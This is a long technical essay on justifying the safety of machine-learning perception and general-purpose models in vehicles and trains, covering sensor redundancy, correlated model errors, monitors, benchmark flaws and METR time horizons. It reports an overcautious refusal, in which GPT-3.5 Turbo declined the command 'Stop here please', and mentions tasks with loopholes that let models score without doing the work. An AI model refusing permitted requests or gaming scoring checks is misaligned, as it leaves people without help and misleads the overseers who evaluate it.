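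Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, quoted by Jalopnik, has argued for using cameras alone because people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough, and because vision had become so good that radar only added noise. Tesla has also said that a method it calls direct photon counting prevents glare from degrading camera performance. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. Cost is another argument for cameras, since cheaper cars can sell in larger numbers and so collect more training data.

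Human drivers show that visible light usually contains enough information for driving, but not that a network trained with Tesla's data and running on Tesla's computer can extract it. People also crash in fog and glare. An additional sensor, even a noisy one, never makes an ideal classifier worse, because the classifier can ignore the readings. A real network may do worse if it has not learned when to rely on the radar. Musk's second argument may therefore have been right about the radar and software that Tesla had in 2021 without being right about radar in general.

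Those who favour more sensors argue that cameras alone are not reliable enough in poor visibility. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* attributes this warning to competitors and many experts. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, and radar works in fog. Adding them requires more hardware, as well as software to handle conflicting sensor readings.

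NHTSA has requested some measurements that could help settle the question. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. It also asks for any comparisons of performance across versions or configurations of the system. Before removing a sensor, a developer would need the same figures to justify the decision.

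A car that needs one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes 105 metres to stop from 108 km/h. If glare prevents its cameras from classifying obstacles more than 60 metres away, it can stop in time only from about 77 km/h or less. Cameras alone could still be adequate if the car reliably detected the shorter range and slowed down. Otherwise, a good benchmark score in clear weather would not justify relying on them in glare.

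The requirement is stricter when there is no driver to warn. Tesla's guide for emergency services describes its Cybercab robotaxi as operating in moderate rain, fog or snow, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The software in such a car has to recognise failing cameras early enough to slow or stop the car by itself.

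## Can the system architecture make up for what the model cannot reach?

The software that has to recognise failing cameras is part of the system architecture. Burton and Herd expect that improving the model will rarely be enough, so most justifications also depend on that architecture. If the evidence keeps falling short of a requirement, they suggest renegotiating the requirement with the team that integrates the system, which may be able to relax it by adding a redundant perception channel. ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends redundancy, according to Pavlitska and colleagues.

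Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, list three architecture patterns that ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests. A non-AI function can serve as a backup, a supervisor can keep the model's outputs within safe limits, or a voter can combine the outputs of several models. Developers can also use these patterns together. Each pattern allows a weaker model to be good enough if the added part works in the cases where the model fails, but separate benchmark scores for the parts do not show whether it does.

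### Two channels that fail together

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either of them detects one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. But a parked van can hide a child from both sensors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They describe it with a number β, the share of each channel's failures that come from causes affecting both. If each channel has the miss rate *p*, then

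joint miss rate = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

| β | Joint miss rate for *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

With β = 0.1, the pair misses about a hundred times as many pedestrians as it would if the channels failed independently. Common causes account for 99% of the joint misses, so a third channel exposed to the same causes would hardly help. Reducing each channel's miss rate tenfold would reduce the joint miss rate about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent channels.

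The benefit also depends on the voting rule. A car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian will also brake for every false detection by either channel. If it brakes only when both report one, it avoids most false braking but misses every pedestrian that either channel misses, up to 2 in 1,000.

### How often models fail on the same inputs

To estimate β for two models, researchers can run both on the same inputs and record whether each was right. A common measure is error consistency, which applies a statistic called Cohen's κ to these records:

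κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) gives κ an interpretation close to that of β. If one model copied the other's result on some share of the inputs and otherwise succeeded or failed independently, κ would equal that share. When both models have the same error rate *p*, κ is also the correlation between their failures, and the joint failure rate is κ*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². For small *p* this is roughly κ*p*, so κ takes the place of β.

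Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured this correlation for pairs of small convolutional networks. Some pairs classified handwritten letters and others classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers varied whether the two networks shared training data, an architecture and a method of setting the starting weights. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation, but statistical tests still rejected independence for every pair.

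Two other studies give a wider range of values. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had vision-language models follow winding paths in pictures and compared repeated runs of the same model. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared different deep networks after fitting an optimal linear classifier to each. It attributes the very high values in earlier work to biases in how that work turned the networks' outputs into decisions.

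The last column of the table shows what each value would mean for two channels that each miss 1 case in 1,000.

| Pair | Correlation or κ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, same training data | 0.71 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Letters, separate training data | 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 |
| CIFAR-10, same training data | 0.74 | 1 in 1,350 |
| CIFAR-10, separate training data | 0.65 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Different deep networks with optimal linear classifiers | 0.23 | 1 in 4,300 |
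| Two runs of the same vision-language model | 0.64 to 0.96 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 1,000 |

Running the same model twice therefore provides almost no useful redundancy. A developer would need a special reason to assume a β much below 0.2 for different networks that process the same images. The figures in the last column are only illustrations. The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained were wrong on about a tenth of the letters and around 30% of the photographs, and nobody can infer from such errors how far the errors of two much better networks would overlap.

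Some evidence suggests that better models share more of their errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compared ten ways of classifying the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The average overlap between two models' errors was 0.471 overall and 0.537 among the four strongest models, even though those four came from quite different families. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors. Nearly all of these pixels belonged to two classes.

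κ can be low even when redundancy does not help, because it cannot be high when the two error rates are very different. Suppose model A fails on 1% of inputs and model B on 10%, including every input on which A fails. Adding B as a second channel prevents none of A's failures, yet κ is only 0.17. Developers should therefore look at the joint failure rate itself.

### When the wrong answers match

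Some architectures compare two channels and raise an alarm if they disagree, so they can handle a joint failure safely as long as the two wrong answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers match, using the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

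Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models had got wrong, so their percentages measure the share of joint failures that a comparison would miss, not β. If β is 0.2 and the wrong answers match 60% of the time, the comparison would miss about 12% of each model's failures.

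*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Shared errors are probably not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since it also gave weaker models equal weight.

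*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because forecasts of surprising events all tend to be wrong in the same direction, but this applies to human forecasters too.

### Different sensors

Channels with different sensors should make fewer of the same errors, since darkness affects a camera but not a lidar. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated several sensors by showing networks up to five views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than separate training did, but not enough to give the benefit of independent channels. Adding a training penalty for making the same errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual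 networks became less accurate.

Views of a digit are much more alike than a camera image and a lidar scan, so these experiments do not give a value of β for a car. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) discusses qualitatively where real sensors share causes of failure. It is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when a disturbance is isolated, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. That assumption can be wrong when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. The combined symptoms can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, and detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

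Using two independent channels could reduce the test data a developer needs, but showing that the channels are independent enough would take about as much data as testing safety directly. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Testing two independent channels separately would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

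The same problem affects the example by Werling and colleagues, which multiplied the separate failure rates of three sensors to get a system failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If no two sensors failed together in the 1,000 encounters, the rule of three shows only that the joint failure rate is below 0.3%, a bound almost 300 times as high as the calculated probability. The lower figure depends on engineering reasons for expecting the sensors to fail independently.

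### Letting the model refuse

A model can pass an input to a fallback when its confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence values are useful, risk falls as the model passes more inputs to the fallback.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this to ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate of at most 2% on the images the network answered, which were almost 60% of the total. The fallback would have to handle the remaining 40% or so. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

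For the whole system, the error rate is

coverage × risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate of the fallback on refused inputs

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, and refusing the 500 least certain inputs removes 80 of them. Its error rate on the other 9,500 is 0.21%. If the fallback fails on 1% of the refused inputs, the system makes 25 errors, or 0.25%. But the refused inputs are unusually difficult, so the fallback may fail more often on them. If it fails on 10%, the system makes 70 errors, and most of the benefit is lost. The fallback's score on an ordinary test set is therefore the wrong figure to use in this calculation.

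Refusals also tend to come in a row. A car that enters a fog bank may refuse every frame for ten minutes, so the fallback has to be able to drive or stop the car safely. Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian usually draws no box, so there is no detection to refuse. To catch such misses, the developer needs a warning about the whole scene rather than a confidence value for each object.

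Combining refusal with redundancy helps less than their separate benefits suggest. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For letters, when the two networks differed in every respect, the correlation between their failures was 0.27 in the most uncertain group and 1.0 in the most certain one. If the system refuses the uncertain images, the remaining errors are mostly ones both networks make confidently. The value of 1.0 is less reliable than it looks, because there are probably few errors in the most certain groups and some may be due to wrong labels.

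Flehmig and colleagues' system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen shows how much an independent fallback can simplify the argument. AI models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. If the gas reaches a flammable concentration, an emergency shutdown that does not use AI closes the valves, whatever the models have predicted. An inaccurate forecast may cause an unnecessary intervention or a late warning, but it cannot disable the shutdown.

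This works because a conventional controller can compare a gas measurement with a limit. Flehmig and colleagues note that such a controller may be unable to process images reliably. A car could brake whenever a simple distance sensor detects something close ahead, but it would still need to recognize a stop sign or a child about to step into the road.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks the model and triggers the fallback when it detects a problem. The assurance template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), written for Britain's defence laboratory, includes guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, as well as recovery actions. Out-of-distribution detection is a kind of environmental monitoring that looks for inputs unlike the training data. For example, a program can score how unusual the network's internal response to an image is and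 raise an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold.

Researchers test such detectors by mixing familiar images with images from other datasets. The usual score is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested many detectors on networks trained on ImageNet. The network's own confidence, used as a detector, scored about 85% on very different images, such as textures, and 76% on images that resembled the training classes. One of the best methods raised the first figure to about 96% but the second only to 78%. A developer who saw only the easier test would greatly overestimate how well the monitor detects images that resemble the training classes.

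Even a monitor with a high score can be hard to use if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar scenes and 5% of the familiar ones. In a million scenes, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags almost 50,000. A car that stopped at every alarm would be useless, and raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar scenes.

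Burton and Herd doubt that developers can show how effective such a monitor is. Nobody has a complete definition of what pedestrians and their surroundings can look like, or can therefore define precisely what counts as unfamiliar. Unfamiliar scenes are also rare, which makes testing harder. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor catches at least 95% of them requires testing it on 60 without a failure. If 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, collecting 60 on the road would take about 600,000 independent scenes, and somebody would have to recognise the unfamiliar ones.

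It is also uncertain how much a perfect monitor would help, because a network can fail on an ordinary image and succeed on a strange one, and it is hard to tell which errors unfamiliarity caused. Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they lead to errors. They also recommend dedicated tests with synthetic and altered images, though these can cover only the kinds of unfamiliarity that somebody has thought of.

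Other monitors check the model's output. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a simple one that checks for dangerous errors in position and speed, such as reporting a car at least 1 metre from its true position, which could put it in the wrong lane. A monitor simpler than the perception system can detect only some of its errors, but engineers can examine the monitor more thoroughly and design it to detect the errors that matter most for safety.

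A monitor can also make a system worse. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) simulated a train that recognises signals with AI, running 500 simulations for each combination of two safeguards. The first safeguard accepted signals only at known positions, and the second checked each detection independently. Both prevented false detections of stop signals. But the two together did worse than the first alone, partly because the second rejected some stop signals that the AI had correctly recognised. Dangerous situations remained likely because the train could still pass a signal that the AI had missed.

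### Obstacle detection for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives a complete calculation for an architecture of this kind. It covers a freight train that has no crew, travels at up to 120 km/h and detects obstacles with cameras. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper takes 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours of operation, as the tolerable rate.

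The basic unit is a module with two channels. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and each has its own camera, processor and power supply. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The full system has three such modules, each with different software and a differently trained network. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

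Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results for both kinds of image processing suggest to them that neither can currently get below 2%. They also assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice a day. The calculation then has three steps:

- A module misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with a probability of 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
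- With 2/24 such events per hour, the hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This rate is about 300 times lower than the tolerable rate, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system is already certifiable with cameras alone. They publish a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but their inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake does not affect the final result.

The result depends almost entirely on whether the three modules miss obstacles independently. To stay within the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the system can miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. A single module misses 1,600 in a million, so at most about 1 in 1,300 of its misses can have a cause that affects all three modules. That is a β of 0.00075, far below any value measured for pairs of networks. With β = 0.1, the hazard rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than a hundred times the limit.

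Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence and propose a test for it. For each image, a program identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the developer has to retrain the network or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues report no results from this test.

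The proposed test compares the parts of an image that the two channels rely on, but this does not show whether their misses are independent. The channels can rely on different parts and still both miss a grey obstacle at dusk. When both detect an obstacle correctly, they should both rely on the pixels that show it, so the test may find a relation even if their misses are independent. Finding no relation would not establish independence either, since a small sample could easily fail to reveal a β of 0.00075.

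Weather is the common cause that the assessment treats most explicitly. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect dense fog or heavy snow, because in dense fog successive images look identical and contain no shapes, and in heavy snow the image resembles noise. The module then reports a failure and the train stops. This does not cover lighter fog, in which the track is still visible but a distant obstacle is not.

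They also propose a way to find kinds of obstacle that the network always misses. The developer divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes whose members it treats alike, then draws random test images until every class has appeared. A statistical calculation gives the number of draws that would probably have revealed an additional, unrecognised class. They prefer this to counting errors, which would take very large samples when errors are rare. But it takes about 3/*u* draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an unrecognised class that makes up a share *u* of obstacles (the rule of three). The method also cannot reveal an obstacle that is missing from the image database.

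Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, so they base their case on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. According to another railway study from the same year, *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), full certification under that standard is not yet achievable. The hazard calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each of the six channels falsely reported an obstacle once a day, the train could make six unnecessary stops a day.

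### Counting joint failures

For the train, the assumption about a single channel would be easy to test. By the rule of three, 75 independent obstacles without a miss would support a miss rate below 4%. Supporting the limit of 1.2 in a million for the whole system would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss.

A benchmark can help show whether redundant channels make up for each other's misses if all the channels process the same scenes, recorded at the same time, and the results list which objects each channel missed. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector are tested on the same 2,000 pedestrians and each misses 20. Their separate scores don't show how many pedestrians both missed, which could be any number from 0 to 20. If the misses were independent, the expected number would be 0.2. If the developer finds 6, the measured joint miss rate is 0.3%, thirty times the 0.01%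 expected under independence. Developers can make this count without training anything if benchmark organisers publish the detectors' outputs for every scene.

Even if the two detectors had no joint misses, the rule of three would only support a claim that the joint miss rate is below 0.15%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.15. A developer who assumes a lower β has to justify it from the design, for example by showing that known causes of camera failure don't affect the lidar. The developer can test that reasoning by counting joint misses separately in fog, in spray and at night, where a common cause is most likely. If the model can refuse scenes or a monitor can flag them, the developer also has to run the fallback on those scenes and count its failures.

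## What changes when the chosen technology is a general-purpose model?

In most of the examples so far, the developer trains a model for one task. Some developers instead propose to buy a large language model, which generates text piece by piece, or a vision-language model, which also takes images as input. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) lists uses ranging from voice recognition to turning a spoken command into a steering action. The supplier trains such a general-purpose model without any particular vehicle in mind.

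This seems to make the justification easier, because the buyer can test the finished model and does not have to argue that training will produce a good one. But the model's behaviour also depends on its version and on its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and a record of earlier steps. If *v* is the version and *h* the harness, the claim becomes:

Pr[ *G*(*i*, *M*ᵥ,ₕ(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ] ≥ *AC*

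A benchmark score supports this claim directly only if the car uses the same *v* and *h* as the test. The supplier may control both. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier can update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot assume that the assured configuration stays fixed.

Suppliers rarely disclose their training data in full, so a buyer cannot rule out that the model has seen the benchmark. A general score also averages over many tasks. If a benchmark has 50 equally weighted tasks, a model that always fails one and always passes the rest scores 98%, even if the failed task is the only one the car needs.

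### Capability and reliability

A model may be capable of a difficult task, in that it completes the task at least some of the time, without being reliable enough to complete it nearly every time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes figures that help to distinguish capability from reliability. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The model itself usually works faster.

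METR fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the length of the task and *H* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Two points are enough to calculate *k* and extend each curve.

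| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 9 min | 7 min |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 29 s | 7 s |
| 99.9% (extrapolated) | 1.7 s | 0.13 s |

Opus 4.5 has twice GPT-5's horizon at 50% success and almost the same horizon at 80%. If the curves hold beyond 80%, Opus 4.5 has a shorter horizon than GPT-5 at every higher success rate. A developer who needs 99.9% success therefore cannot choose between two models by their 50% horizons. The comparison between these two models is rough because METR (2026) gives an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. Across many models, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

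Nobody has measured the values in the last three rows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, and very short ones. The result would also depend heavily on methodological choices and any broken tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Shortening a half-hour task to two minutes may therefore do little for reliability.

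So the horizons do not show that Opus 4.5 fails a 99.9% requirement, and they cannot show that it passes. At its 80% horizon, a model fails 20% of the time, which is 200 times the 0.1% that the requirement allows. Even if a model passed all 228 tasks in METR's newer suite, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 1.3%.

The failures also concentrate on particular tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running a task again helps only where results are mixed. Restricting the model to tasks on which it always succeeded would not rule out failures, because METR normally runs each task only six times. Six successes in six runs are consistent with a failure probability as high as 39% on that task, at 95% confidence.

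The horizons depend on uncertain estimates of human working time. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its newer suite that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling time changed by less than 10%. Such an error would matter more to a safety engineer, who would need the horizon itself, than to a forecaster, who mainly needs the doubling time.

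### Longer tasks and real work

Newer models have much longer horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% success horizon of about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in early 2026. That is almost nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, but the model still fails one in five tasks of that length.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

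Success rates also drop when the work is less tidy than a benchmark. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own researchers gave to AI models. From these, Naam derives an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projecting general capability scores onto METR's scale gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam is arguing against fast forecasts of AI progress, though he raised the OpenAI figure because some of the tasks may have been ambiguous or unsolvable. METR would expect some gap, because its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most real work depends on context and can't be scored automatically.

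Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Office work is very different from driving, but the result is relevant because a buyer of a general-purpose model is likely to infer from a high overall score that the model will perform adequately on one particular job.

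In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) directly measured the reliability of 14 models working as agents, using tools and taking several steps. Their twelve measures cover whether an agent gives consistent results, withstands small changes to the task, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. A developer can use the same four categories to write requirements, such as a limit on how often the model gives different answers to the same command.

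### Faulty questions and remembered answers

Faulty labels limit how small an error rate a benchmark can measure, and they can also lead researchers to stop using the benchmark too early. If 5% of the labels are faulty, a score of 95% may look like the practical maximum, and researchers move on to harder tasks without learning whether the model still fails on some of the easy ones.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They ran leading models on questions from 15 popular benchmarks and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous questions, so the remaining errors were much more likely to be the models' own. The best models of the time still failed some elementary word problems. Some failures followed a pattern, with certain models tending to name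 the first of two events when asked which happened second.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may not fail in the same ways. The method is still useful to developers, because a clean test of simple cases from the operating domain can reveal a pattern of failure that an average score on hard questions hides. Its main weakness is that when all the models agree with a wrong label, nobody examines the question.

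Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of labels. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes the tests for that fault. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who repaired every fault correctly might therefore score only 84%.

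OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This raises scores instead of lowering them, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a test that depends on an unstated detail. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

METR had similar trouble with its own tasks. When it revised the original 170, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more. Most of these changes were to tasks with confusing descriptions, errors in the scoring program, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work.

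Even a new, private test set can leak if the model runs on the supplier's server, because every test sends the questions to the supplier. METR runs open models on its private tasks only through providers that agree not to retain any data.

### The model and its harness

The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows how much a score can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every supplier's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the text a model keeps available as it works.

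Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. The score from the standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, while the other score is closer to what OpenAI's model can do with software designed for it. A car maker can rely on the higher score only if the car will run that software too. If the car's computer can store only a short record of earlier steps, it's possible that neither score applies.

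The effect is often smaller. When METR moved its original tasks to new evaluation software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only for o3 and an older model, GPT-4o. The developer has to measure the effect for the chosen model, and test again if the model or the harness changes.

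The higher the required reliability, the more tests there are to repeat. If the supplier updates the model every month and nothing limits what an update can change, the 3,000 successful tests needed to support 99.9% reliability become 36,000 a year. A contract that keeps one version available would reduce that number, as would a model whose weights the developer can download and store, although Feakins and colleagues note that even with the weights, a developer has little ability to make targeted changes to the model.

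### Are some false statements unavoidable?

Language models sometimes state false things fluently and with apparent confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of these errors are a statistically predictable result of the first phase of training, in which the model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. The paper derives a lower limit on how many false statements the model will generate, even assuming that the text contains no errors.

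The argument compares generating statements with recognising true ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. We can use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. We test this classifier on statements of which half are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Suppose it accepts a share *x* of the false statements and rejects a share *y* of the valid ones.

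- The accepted false statements number *x* × |*E*|, and each has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore generates one of them with a probability of at least *x*.
- The rejected valid statements make up a share *y* of the true distribution. A calibrated model must generate low-probability statements about that often. Valid ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, so the rest are false.

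Since the classifier's error rate is (*x* + *y*)/2, adding the two parts gives

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the chosen threshold. If there are far more false statements than valid ones and the calibration is good, the model generates false statements at least about twice as often as the classifier errs.

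Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the probability that the next question is about a fact the model has never seen. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

Like the Bayes error, this limit can rule out a technology only when its assumptions hold. The questions must come from the same distribution as the training text, the facts must be impossible to infer from other facts, and the model must remain calibrated and answer rather than abstain. Later training can change the model's calibration. Recognising a stop sign follows a pattern, so the birthday result does not apply to it.

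Kalai and colleagues themselves give the most important reply, which is that a model may decline to answer. A program that looks up known answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no false statements of this kind. The limit does not apply to it because it does not reproduce the distribution of its training text.

Most benchmarks discourage models from admitting ignorance, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or declining to answer. Guessing can then only raise the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors.

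Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be and subtracting *c*/(1 − *c*) points for a wrong answer, where *c* is the required confidence. A wrong answer loses 9 points at *c* = 90% and 999 points at *c* = 99.9%. A developer could rescore published results this way if the benchmark records abstentions separately. Whether an abstention is safe depends on what the car does next.

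### Voice commands in a car

Feakins and colleagues found a case in which a language model made a dangerous error by refusing a request. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a driver speaks a command, the program Whisper transcribes it, and a language model selects a script that controls the vehicle. In a test without a real car, someone said "Stop here please", and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request.

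The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, built a safety argument around the hazard of delayed steering. One branch covers delays caused by latency, under ISO 21448. The other covers value misalignment, under ISO/PAS 8800, where value alignment means that the system behaves in line with human values and intentions. Choosing the model is a control measure in both branches, so the argument needs evidence much like that for Burton and Herd's G4.1.

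Four models each received 30 spoken commands: ten for motorways, ten for intersections and ten for parking. The table shows the time from speech to action and the distance a car would cover at 108 km/h during the longest delay.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 138 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 136 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 157 m |
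| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model alone) | 105.1 s | 3.2 km |

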